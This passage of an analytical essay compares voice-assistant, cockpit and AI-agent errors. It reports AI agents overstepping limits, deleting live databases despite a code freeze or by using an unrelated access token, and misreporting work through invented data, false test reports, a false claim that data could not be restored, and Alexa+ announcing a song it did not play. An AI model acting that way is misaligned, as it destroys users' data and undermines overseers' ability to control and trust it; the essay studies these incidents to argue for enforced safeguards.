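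But the steps were almost certainly not independent. The same conversation reached the same microphones throughout, so if distance or background noise made it hard to recognise at the first step, it probably did at the others too. After asking "To whom?", the system also tries to match what it hears to a name, and after "right?" to a yes or a no, so it may accept a poor match that it would have ignored a minute earlier.

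According to Amazon, the confirmation question named the contact, so anyone who heard it could have noticed the error. The couple evidently didn't hear it, and the system couldn't distinguish their conversation from an answer. A confirmation step protects people only if a person who understood the question gives the approval. Here the recogniser that had made the first three errors also interpreted the reply, much as a single employee in Hawaii could both issue and confirm an alert.

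A tap on a phone would have been a far better confirmation, because background conversation can't trigger it. The Chinese proposal that drivers move a stalk to confirm a command to switch off the headlights relies on the same principle. The extra effort seems worthwhile for messages, since the recipient can't unhear a recording. The couple learned of the error only because the recipient called. KPBS also mentions a North Carolina man who reported in 2017 that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

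### One broadcast, many speakers

A broadcast can set off smart speakers in thousands of homes at once. In January 2017, a San Diego television station covered the story of a six-year-old in Dallas whose family's Echo had reportedly ordered a $170 dollhouse and a large quantity of cookies. According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, the presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Some viewers' Echos then reportedly tried to order dollhouses too.

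They may not have bought any. The fact-checking site Snopes found no confirmed orders among the viewers and couldn't get its own two devices to order anything without a spoken "yes". Amazon told Snopes that this confirmation was required. If so, the confirmation step that failed in Portland worked in San Diego. One likely reason is that the presenter said a single sentence and moved on, so Alexa didn't hear a "yes" after its question, whereas the couple in Portland kept talking.

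Three months later, Burger King did the same thing deliberately. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an ad in which an actor playing an employee explained that 15 seconds was too short to list a Whopper's ingredients, then said "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" to trigger viewers' speakers. Google Home devices answered by reading from Wikipedia. Pranksters edited the article to add "toenails" and "cyanide" to the ingredients, according to International Business Times' *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

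Within three hours, Google stopped its devices from answering Burger King's ad, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017). Burger King then changed the audio and ran a new version during two late-night shows. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017) quotes a company spokeswoman boasting that the new version "100% triggered" the speakers.

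None of these broadcasts did much harm, but some affected household equipment. KPBS reports that a 2016 NPR story about the Echo reset a listener's thermostat. AdExchanger reports that viewers' devices responded to the line "Okay, Google, turn off the lights" in Google's 2017 Super Bowl advertisement. When thermostats had only dials, a broadcast could not have accidentally turned down thousands of them at once. These errors could happen without a language model, as long as many devices used the same wake word and picked up the same audio.

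Such errors are also easier to detect because they happen on many devices at once. Schönherr and colleagues found that each Echo stored acoustic fingerprints of about 50 recordings to ignore, mostly current Amazon advertisements, and that Amazon's servers checked against a larger set. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon detects a spike in activations with the same audio and automatically tells the devices to stop. This method can't detect one family's misunderstood conversation, and it works only if the company reacts before the devices act. A small change in the audio can also easily defeat a block on a known recording, as Burger King's second advertisement showed.

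### Fewer refusals, more guesses

Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in March 2025, and Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home that October. The older assistants worked best with fairly fixed commands. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, Alexa+ users don't have to memorise commands or device names, and can say "It's dark in this room" to have the lighting adjusted.

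Reviewers agree that this often works. The Consumer Reports reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink" instead of the "kitchen sink light", and Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan after a remark about a damp bathroom. He liked it enough to start using his Echos much more often. But when he ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got his home address and destination wrong, even though it gave the correct home address when asked.

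Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, a test from June 2026, describes the change most directly. The reply "Sorry, I don't know that one" had almost disappeared. Instead, Alexa+ asked clarifying questions and then usually gave a reasonable answer, but sometimes it confidently gave a wrong one. It said that a 24-metre-deep Austrian lake was only a few metres deep, probably because it had confused the lake with a shallower one of a similar name. The tester noticed only because he knew people dive there.

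A refusal is an annoying but safe error, because nothing happens and the person knows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old assistant refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and carries out 10 wrongly, while its replacement refuses 20 and carries out 20 wrongly. Wrong actions double, but total failures fall from 110 to 40, so most people would call the new assistant better. If people also use it twice as often, wrong actions quadruple.

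The published tests can't supply the real numbers, because none of them gave the same commands to an old assistant and its replacement. The reviewer David Pogue came closest to a systematic test. For *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, he gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half of them right. He took many of the tasks from Amazon's list of suggestions, and the old Alexa couldn't have done some of them. Amazon replied that his experience wasn't typical and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

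The failures he encountered are more informative than his score. He asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got "'Round Midnight" by another artist. When he complained, Alexa+ announced "Take Five" and played a third piece. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for particular songs. An accurate refusal would have spared him those hours. Alexa+ substituted other music and said it had played the right song, like the web agent that listed a missing side dish as added to the cart.

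Refusals and silence haven't disappeared, either. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* reports that Alexa+ sometimes ignores commands, whereas earlier versions generally responded on the first try. 9to5Mac, summarising a New York Times review, describes more fluent conversation but less reliable basic commands. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) describes how a reviewer who had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and play the radio turned Alexa+ off in November 2026, after a week, because it had spoiled what used to work. Annoyed users are more likely to write such articles, but reviewers who otherwise disagree about the product make the same complaint.

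For Gemini for Home, the best evidence of particular errors is the list of repairs. In release notes from the spring of 2026, which the company prepares with Gemini's help, Google (2026) describes these changes:

- "Turn off all lights" now applies only to the current home, for people who have more than one.
- "Turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights.
- Gemini is better at telling a "lamp" from a "light".
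- Gemini no longer mixes up AM and PM when setting an alarm.

Most of these are plausible errors. Someone who turns off "all lights" and sees the room go dark has no reason to suspect that the lights in a holiday home went off too. The notes show that valid commands with the wrong scope or value reached people's homes, but they don't give error rates, and some of the faults may be older than Gemini.

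The errors can also affect many homes at once without a broadcast. In *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests*, Steele (2026) reported on 17 November a burst of complaints, mostly from the previous 24 hours. One user asked for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and got an album called *Live in the Yellow Submarine*. The timing suggests a shared cause, such as a change on Google's or Spotify's servers, although a popular forum post can also prompt people to report older problems. A wrong album does no damage, and people can hear the error within seconds.

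Google is still fixing basic functions in Gemini for Home. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, wrote on 12 November that simple tasks such as turning off the bedroom lights had become "recurring headaches". On 25 November, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, reported that some users were starting to like the assistant, mainly because it had become faster. The added speed is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the assistant chooses the right lamp more often.

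### Asking again or guessing

When a request is ambiguous, an assistant can ask what the person meant or act on its best guess. Let *q* be the chance that the guess is right, *h* the expected harm of a wrong guess, after allowing for the chance that somebody catches it, and *a* the annoyance of being asked. If asking always reveals what the person meant, it is better to ask when (1 − *q*) × *h* is greater than *a*.

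Suppose a question causes one unit of annoyance. If turning on the wrong lamp causes two units, the assistant should guess whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If unlocking the wrong door does as much harm as 1,000 units, it should ask unless it is more than 99.9 percent sure. An assistant that is equally cautious about everything will ask too often about lamps or too rarely about doors. Google lists fewer "unnecessary questions" as an improvement, which is probably right for lights and timers but would be a poor goal for locks.

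Clarifying questions don't always work, though. When Pogue ordered Thai food, Alexa+ asked whether to use Uber Eats or Grubhub, and he had to answer "Grubhub" four times. During another request, it showed him four possible answers on the screen, including "ASAP", then heard his "ASAP" as something like "Hey Shaq". Asking a question also keeps the microphone open for the reply, which gives the system another chance to act on speech that wasn't meant for it.

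Google and Amazon now both keep the microphone open for a few seconds even after an ordinary answer, so that people can continue without repeating the wake word. Google's version is optional and has a filter for background chatter. Amazon's was on by default in the Notebookcheck test. The tester set a timer while cooking and went on talking to his parents. A few minutes later Alexa+ spoke again, and he eventually discovered that it had deleted the timer. He blames the open microphone, but after several minutes Alexa+ could also have mistaken something else for its wake word. Filters can also fail. In October 2026, Google was still fixing speakers that announced "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*).

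For commands that are easy to reverse, an assistant can often act without asking first and then say what it did. Google shortened "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM" to "Alarm set for 9 AM", which keeps the time, so a person can still notice that the alarm should have been for the evening. This works only if the person is listening. Alexa+ spoke around the time the timer disappeared, but the family was talking and nobody took in what it said.

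## Cockpit controls before AI

Home assistants can make the same wrong choice in many houses, and the choice often looks reasonable. Both problems predate language models. In the 1940s, American military pilots kept confusing the same few levers, and the psychologists who collected their accounts largely blamed the cockpits.

### One slip, many pilots

During the Second World War, B-17 bombers crashed on landing surprisingly often, even though the aircraft worked and their pilots were well trained. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes how Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, traced the crashes to two controls. One moved the landing gear, and the other moved the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly enough to land. The controls sat side by side, looked almost identical and were used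 one after the other. Pilots who meant to retract the flaps often retracted the landing gear instead.

Pilots of the C-47 transport rarely confused the landing-gear and flap controls, unlike B-17 pilots, because the C-47's two controls were further apart and worked differently. This comparison only suggests that the slips were not random, because Walsh gives no accident counts and bomber and transport crews flew different missions. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the B-17's landing-gear lever and a wedge to its flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared. This is better evidence because the improvement happened within one type of aircraft.

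Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at the same laboratory, looked for such patterns more systematically. In 1947 they analysed 460 accounts of errors in operating cockpit controls and concluded, in a passage that Walsh quotes, that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill. An old newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives figures from what is almost certainly the same study. In half of the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control. In nearly a fifth, the pilot failed to move a control by the right amount or fast enough, and in nearly another fifth, the pilot forgot to do something.

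In about one error in five, pilots confused the handles that control engine power. They had to move these handles in one order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had them arranged in that order. In one error in eight, or nearly 60 of the 460 accounts, pilots confused the flap and wheel controls.

Pilots also misread the same instruments in the same ways. For *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make, and kept the accounts anonymous. In 36 of the 270 errors they collected, the pilot misread the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The altimeter had several pointers on one dial, so a pilot could read one correctly and another wrongly. An altitude that is wrong by 1,000 feet usually looks as plausible as the right one. In another 19 cases, the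 pilot misjudged which way the aircraft was banking, a mistake that can lead a pilot to make the bank steeper while trying to correct it.

These findings only partly contradict the idea that slips are random and independent. Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but can rarely predict when or how many. Different B-17 pilots reached for the wrong lever on different days, and nobody could have predicted which pilot would be next. But the errors had a shared cause, so they kept taking the same form. A shared cause also makes a second pilot a weaker check, because a confusing altimeter that misleads one pilot may well mislead the other.

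The accounts also qualify Schneier and Sanders' argument that human errors are fairly easy to anticipate. Pilots' confusion of flaps and wheels became predictable only after somebody had compared many such errors, even though it looks obvious in hindsight. According to Woods and Cook, accident investigators in 1947 were still attributing the resulting crashes to the pilots.

Fitts and Jones's figures don't measure how often pilots made these errors, because their accounts, like Alexander's incident reports, cover only errors that people remembered and chose to describe. Woods and Cook add that pilots often noticed their errors before they caused harm, and that accidents usually happened only when something else also went wrong.

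Air Force Magazine (1947) presents a fatal crash as an adjustment error, in which a pilot doesn't set a control precisely enough. A fighter pilot flying over jungle noticed a fuel pressure problem. He adjusted the propeller and the fuel mixture, but didn't switch fuel tanks until his flight leader told him to. He then reported the same trouble, and the engine stopped. He tried to land on a sandbank, hit the riverbank and drowned. The men who recovered the aircraft traced the failure to the lever for the empty tank. The pilot had apparently chosen the right remedy but carried it out incompletely. Because he thought he had switched tanks, he had little reason to try the lever again.

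Most of the remedies the magazine lists are changes to the equipment. One is a warning light inside each engine's feathering button, which turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air after the engine fails. The light would come on when that engine lost power, so pilots would see the warning on the button they needed to press. Another is to make the flap and landing-gear controls move in distinctly different ways. Both changes would make slips less frequent. An interlock that prevented the wheels from retracting while they carried the aircraft's weight would instead have stopped the slip from doing harm.

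Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, gives a numerical argument for reducing the largest source of error first. Suppose the people in a system contribute a typical error of 50 units and the machine 10. If the two are uncorrelated, the total is about 51, so a perfect machine would reduce the total error by only about 2 percent. Fitts was writing about errors of measurement and control rather than wrong commands, but a similar point applies to voice: if most wrong commands come from vague requests, a perfect speech recogniser would not prevent most of them.

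These patterns aren't limited to aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) asked people adapted versions of the same questions about cars and computers, and found that control errors were very similar in both. A comparison between manual and AI interfaces should therefore not assume that each person's manual errors are independent of everyone else's, because people who use the same badly arranged touchscreen will tend to press the same wrong button.

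### Strasbourg and the missing decimal point

By the 1990s, pilots were giving many of their commands to computers as numbers and letters. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned a different approach but switched after the controller warned them of a delay. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft began its final descent at about the right place. It descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800 and hit a mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

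The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* describes a descent that lasted less than a minute. The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and should have been at about 4,300 feet after two nautical miles. Instead, it had lost more than three times as much height as planned and hit the ground at 2,620 feet.

The A320's autopilot let the pilot specify a descent by flight-path angle in one mode and by vertical speed in another. The approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, infers from the cockpit recording that the crew intended that angle, and suggests that they may have selected the vertical-speed mode by mistake. The control panel then showed "-33", short for 3,300 feet per minute, which differs from the figure for the intended angle, "-3.3", only by a decimal point.

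This was the leading hypothesis, but the commission couldn't establish directly what the crew had done. It therefore started from the steep descent and repeatedly divided the possible causes into two groups:

1. Either the aircraft responded normally to the crew's commands, or it didn't.
2. If it did, either the crew intended the steep descent, or they didn't.
3. If they didn't intend it, either they misunderstood which mode was active, or they knew the mode and misjudged the value.
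4. If they misunderstood the mode, either they forgot to change it, or they tried to change it and did so wrongly.

The investigators then used the recordings, the wreckage and reports of known defects to rule out branches. The autopilot was engaged until the impact, almost certainly in vertical-speed mode, and its mode hadn't changed during the final turn and the start of the descent, except to end level flight. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned anything unusual about the instruments or the aircraft's behaviour. The evidence fits a mode error well, but doesn't prove it. Such an error would be a lapse if the crew forgot to change the mode, or a slip if they tried and failed.

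Airbus pilots learned to enter a command on the control panel, then check the command and its result on the main flight display. But that display didn't show the target value. The Commission of Investigation found that the display's symbols didn't give pilots the best chance of noticing that they had confused two modes, and recommended adding the target value. It also wanted the control panel to show descent values unambiguously, in their ordinary units; "-3300" would have been much harder to mistake for 3.3 degrees.

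The captain had shown that he could notice an abnormal descent. About seven weeks earlier, he was levelling off in another A320 when its descent rate unexpectedly rose to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overrode the autopilot. Any increase was a sign of trouble then, whereas at Strasbourg he expected to descend and only the rate was wrong. Only 162 of his 8,806 flying hours were on the A320, so he may also have been less familiar with how its displays should look during a normal approach.

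An alarm that measured the distance to the ground could have warned the crew, whatever had caused the descent. Flight International reports that the French authorities didn't require one, and that Air Inter had chosen not to install it because it produced many false alarms. Voice assistants that ask too many questions have a similar problem, since a protection can't catch errors if people won't tolerate it.

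Within a month of the crash, the French aviation authority warned operators about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the commission's view that the design of the controls tended to make certain errors more likely. Airbus later changed the design. The commission also cautioned that reporting channels always understate how often problems happen. Other crews may have confused the modes and corrected themselves without telling anyone.

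### Cali and the wrong "R"

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a late change of arrival route left the crew in a hurry. The captain wanted to fly towards Rozo, a radio beacon near Cali, and entered "R" in the flight computer. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data-Entry Errors Can Lead Aircraft Off Course* explains that the computer recognised Rozo only by its full name. "R" meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, 244 kilometres away. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and later hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

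The captain entered "R" for Rozo because the charts identified it that way, but the code meant something else in the computer. Aeronautica Civil's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, the official Colombian report, lists this difference in naming as a contributing factor. The error closely resembles a voice assistant's choice of the wrong bedroom, but it involved no language model.

A range check couldn't have caught the error, because pilots sometimes need to fly to Bogotá. The computer would have needed a rule that took the destination into account, such as one that asks for confirmation before a large turn away from the airport. Such a rule would occasionally interrupt a pilot with a good reason to turn, but the protection is worth a brief interruption during an approach between mountains.

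Both pilots had the chance to notice the error, but the first officer didn't verify the entry, and neither pilot checked how it would change the flight path. The new route led well away from Cali, so a look at the map should have revealed the error. However, according to the official findings reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, the computer removed all the intermediate points from the display when a crew selected a direct route. Those points would have helped the pilots compare their position with the route on the chart.

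The crew discovered the error and began to turn back, but by then mountains were in the way. Unlike the aircraft at Strasbourg, this one had a ground-proximity alarm. When it sounded, the pilots tried to climb but did not retract the speed brakes, which are wing panels that increase drag and reduce lift. The original error came from a mismatch between charts and software, but leaving the speed brakes extended was an ordinary lapse, and it spoiled the crew's last chance to recover.

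### Dials and screens in small aircraft

Accidents such as these can show how an interface misleads people, but only a comparison between similar machines can show whether it is more dangerous than the one it replaced. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had an unusually good chance to make such a comparison when makers of light aircraft began to replace mechanical dials with computer screens, known as *glass cockpits*. It compared the accident records of more than 8,000 small piston-engined aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, some with dials and some with screens.

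IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Study Shows That Introducing "Glass Cockpits" in General Aviation Doesn't Lead* reports that aircraft with glass cockpits had about 1.0 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2006 and 2007, compared with about 0.4 for aircraft with dials. The NTSB had expected the screens to make flying safer. The total accident rate was lower with glass cockpits. In the formula for expected harm, this would mean that the new interface reduced the frequency of accidents but made the average accident more severe.

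The difference may instead come from how people used the two groups of aircraft. Among the aircraft that crashed, those with dials were more often on short training flights with two pilots on board, and those with screens were more often on longer private or business trips with one pilot. Student pilots have many minor accidents, such as hard landings, while a pilot on a long trip is more likely to meet bad weather far from an airport.

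An example with invented numbers shows how much this could explain. Suppose the instruments make no difference. Training flights have 5 accidents per 100,000 hours, of which 0.2 are fatal, and trips have 3, of which 1.2 are fatal.

| Fleet | Hours spent on training | Hours spent on trips | All accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dials | 80% | 20% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
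| Mostly screens | 20% | 80% | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In the example, the fleet with screens has fewer accidents and more fatal ones, as in the real data, even though the screens had no effect. The real difference in use may have been smaller, so the example doesn't show that the new displays were harmless. The pilots in the glass-cockpit accidents also tended to have more experience and higher qualifications, which ought to have helped them. The title of Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* summarizes the result well. The study gives good reason to doubt that the screens made flying much safer, but only weak reason to think they caused deaths.

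The NTSB noted that glass cockpits are complex and differ in function and design between aircraft. In *Safety Recommendation* (2010), it made six recommendations to the aviation regulator about the transition to these cockpits. Pilots can't transfer habits between two screens as easily as between two sets of standard dials. Voice assistants have a similar problem, since a request that is safe in one car may switch off the headlights in another.

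The study is also a warning about future comparisons of voice and manual control. If people use voice mainly on motorways and buttons mainly in town, the crash rates will differ even if the interfaces are equally safe. Researchers would need to compare similar journeys or randomly choose which cars have the voice interface switched on.

### Reading back a clearance

Air traffic control has long had a confirmation step for spoken commands. A controller tells a pilot to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for any difference. To measure how well this works, researchers have used recordings of real radio traffic, which include errors that pilots and controllers didn't notice and so wouldn't have reported.

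In American recordings from the 1990s, at most 1 percent of pilots' read-backs contained an error, and controllers left 40 percent of those errors uncorrected. The figures were far worse in a later analysis of only the controllers who handle aircraft near airports.

| Recordings | Read-backs with an error | Errors left uncorrected | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 read-backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, several kinds of air traffic control | up to 1% | 40% | up to 4 |
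| Later, near airports only | 6% | 92% | 55 |

Pilots and controllers almost certainly didn't become this much worse. Researchers who used stricter definitions probably counted small departures that a controller would sensibly ignore. For example, a report by the Flight Safety Foundation (1997) describes an analysis in which 40 percent of 2,500 units of controllers' speech contained at least one communication error, and suggests that controllers often left out key words. Most of those omissions must have been harmless, or the radio would have been useless. The lower figures are probably closer to the rate of errors that could matter, though they still include many errors that another safeguard would catch.

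Even in the better result, controllers corrected only about 60 percent of the errors, although they knew what they had said and were trained to listen for mistakes. At that rate, 20 of the 50 voice errors in the earlier calculation would remain uncaught, against 13 with manual control. People at home have fewer distractions than a busy controller, but they have no duty to listen.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) note that pilots in studies from the 1990s made more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex. A voice assistant that confirms five changes in one sentence is likely to have the same difficulty.

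Expectations can make the check fail on both sides. In 386 incident reports about these exchanges, the leading contributing factors were similar call signs on one frequency, pilots who heard the clearance they expected, and busy controllers. When two aircraft have similar call signs, one pilot may accept a correctly worded instruction meant for the other, an error like cooling the wrong bedroom.

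Even an accurate read-back doesn't catch some errors. If a controller says the wrong altitude and the pilot repeats it, the controller has to notice their own mistake, and some of the reports describe controllers who didn't. Read-back also can't catch mistakes the pilot makes afterward. The captain in Alexander's sample who understood 8,000 feet but entered 3,000 would have repeated the clearance correctly. A controller can still see on radar that the aircraft has gone too low.

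### What still sets AI errors apart

Manual controls can also produce repeated and plausible errors, so neither quality is unique to AI. The clearest remaining difference is how easily people can find the errors in advance. Anyone who looked at the B-17's controls could see that two of them were nearly identical, and comparing the charts with the flight computer's database could reveal that "R" led to Bogotá. The computer would also have made the same choice the next time. A language model's choice can change when a person rewords the request or mentions something else first, and engineers have no panel or list they can check to see which requests it will confuse.

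Developers can still find patterns by testing, such as errors clustering in argument values. But a test covers only the wordings tried, and its results may stop applying after an update. By contrast, the rubber-tyred wheel on a B-17's lever kept working as long as it stayed attached. Retraining a language model to fix one confusion may create another elsewhere, so engineers need to repeat the old tests as well as check the repair.

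AI interfaces can also misreport what they did. At Strasbourg, the panel's "-33" accurately described the command but was easy to misread, so careful pilots could in principle have understood it. Alexa+, however, announced "Take Five" while playing something else, and being careful does not help a listener whose only information is wrong. Ordinary software can largely prevent such false reports by writing the confirmation from the machine's actual settings.

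Language may also give an AI interface an advantage over the flight computer at Cali. A model given data showing that the aircraft was about to land could have prompted the captain to confirm whether he meant Rozo, near Cali, or Romeo, in Bogotá. Simpler software could have displayed the same prompt every time by comparing each beacon's distance from the destination.

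## Destructive commands typed by engineers and run by AI agents

Computer administration allows a closer comparison than aviation, because an engineer and an AI agent can hold the same permissions and run the same commands. Engineers who look after websites mostly type their commands, and one line can delete a database or shut down a large group of servers, whether an engineer or an agent sends it. People usually type their requests to these agents too, so the agent has no speech to mishear. When an agent runs a wrong command, either the request was wrong or the agent misinterpreted it.

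### Two errors typed by hand

Late on 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, were trying to repair a spare copy of its main database. The spare had fallen behind the live copy, so they had to empty its directory and copy everything again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the copying program kept hanging without a useful message. One engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the directory again, but he mistakenly deleted the live server's directory instead.

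The engineer noticed his mistake after a second or two and stopped the command. According to GitLab's first account of the incident, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left.

Deleting the live copy was a slip, because the engineer meant to delete the spare. The servers were named db1 and db2, which are about as easy to confuse as the B-17's levers. But the plan to delete the spare was also a mistake, because the copying program was working normally. It waits silently until the live server starts sending data. The engineer noticed his slip almost at once, but a colleague who had been away at the time had to point out the mistake later.

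The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error, and a mail server had rejected the emails reporting this. GitLab restored the site from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test about six hours before the deletion; the next most recent copy was almost a day old. The site was down for about 18 hours, and customers permanently lost the changes they had made in the six hours before the deletion, including roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new accounts.

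Among other changes, GitLab planned hourly copies of the database, automatic tests of its backups, and command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is using. It prioritized recovery over blocking dangerous commands because a safer delete command would not help if a disk were damaged.

Four weeks later, an Amazon engineer was following a written procedure to remove a few servers from S3, Amazon's file storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that the engineer entered one input to the command incorrectly, so it removed far more capacity than intended. Two parts of S3 had to restart completely, including the index that records where every file is. Storage in the region took 4 hours and 17 minutes to return to normal, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed.

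This was probably another slip, though AWS doesn't say whether the engineer mistyped the value or misread the procedure, or how the engineer noticed. The failure was obvious to customers because S3 stopped answering requests. For two hours AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its status page, because the page's controls depended on S3.

AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity. This check works whether a person or an AI agent sends the command.

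### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by typing requests to an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the system, but by SaaStr's account the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent ran a command called db:push and gave as its reason that the database appeared empty. Commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the program's code. They are meant for development, and they can delete any data that no longer fits, as Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains.

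The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of why it ran the command, weaker than the commands it ran, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The agent's next error could have done more harm than the deletion. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he did, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. Before the deletion, Lemkin had caught it covering up faults with invented data and false test reports. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

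Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and nothing in its software enforced the freeze, which was only a text instruction. Replit responded by separating the databases, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. The separation is the most useful change, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions again. The agent did ignore them again on 20 July, when it broke another of Lemkin's freezes within seconds.

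### Two deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, described his own case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He managed the platform's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a *state file*, a list of the resources it has created.

On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. He had just changed computers and left Terraform's state file, which records the existing infrastructure, on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

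The agent began removing them through Amazon's command-line tool. Grigorev then copied over the old state file for the agent to use for comparison. The agent instead replaced the current state file with it, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it couldn't finish the job with the command-line tool and would use Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the real platform, and the command deleted its database, network and servers.

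Grigorev discovered this when he found the site down. The automatic backups were gone too, but Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since enabled deletion protection, stored separate backups and begun testing every night that he can restore one. He no longer lets the agent run any Terraform commands.

Grigorev blames himself, with some reason. Claude had advised him to keep the two websites' equipment separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He was also experienced. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he teaches Terraform in his courses. Like the pilots who checked familiar procedures less carefully than new problems, he may have accepted the agent's proposal more readily because of his experience.

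The other case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, he writes, the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database.

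To do this, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one that Crane had stored in an unrelated file for managing web addresses, and used it to send one delete command to the hosting company, Railway. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging.

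If that explanation is right, the harm resembled GitLab's, because a command intended for a spare copy ran on the live one. But the GitLab engineer chose a sound target and ran the command on the wrong server, whereas the agent's command apparently rested on a wrong assumption about what its target was. That makes the agent's action a mistake, and the result would have given the agent no sign of an error.

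*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, describes an odd gap in the company's protections. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by a program, such as an AI agent, took effect at once.

Crane complains that every Railway token carries full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though the creation process made it easy to end up with the broadest kind. A token limited to one project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database, so the undo period was probably a more important protection than narrower tokens.

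The most recent backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered everything and now applies the 48-hour delay to commands from programs as well.

### When an interface stops translating

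In the thermostat example, the person decides what should happen, and the language model translates that decision into a form the machine accepts. An agent starts choosing the commands when the person leaves part of the decision open.

| What the person has settled | What is left to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action and its target | The form of the command | "Set the bedroom to sixteen" |
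| The result | The method | Grigorev's request to delete the duplicates |
| A wider task | What to change along the way | PocketOS, where the agent deleted a volume over a login problem |
| That nothing may change | Nothing, but the agent acted anyway | Replit during the freeze |

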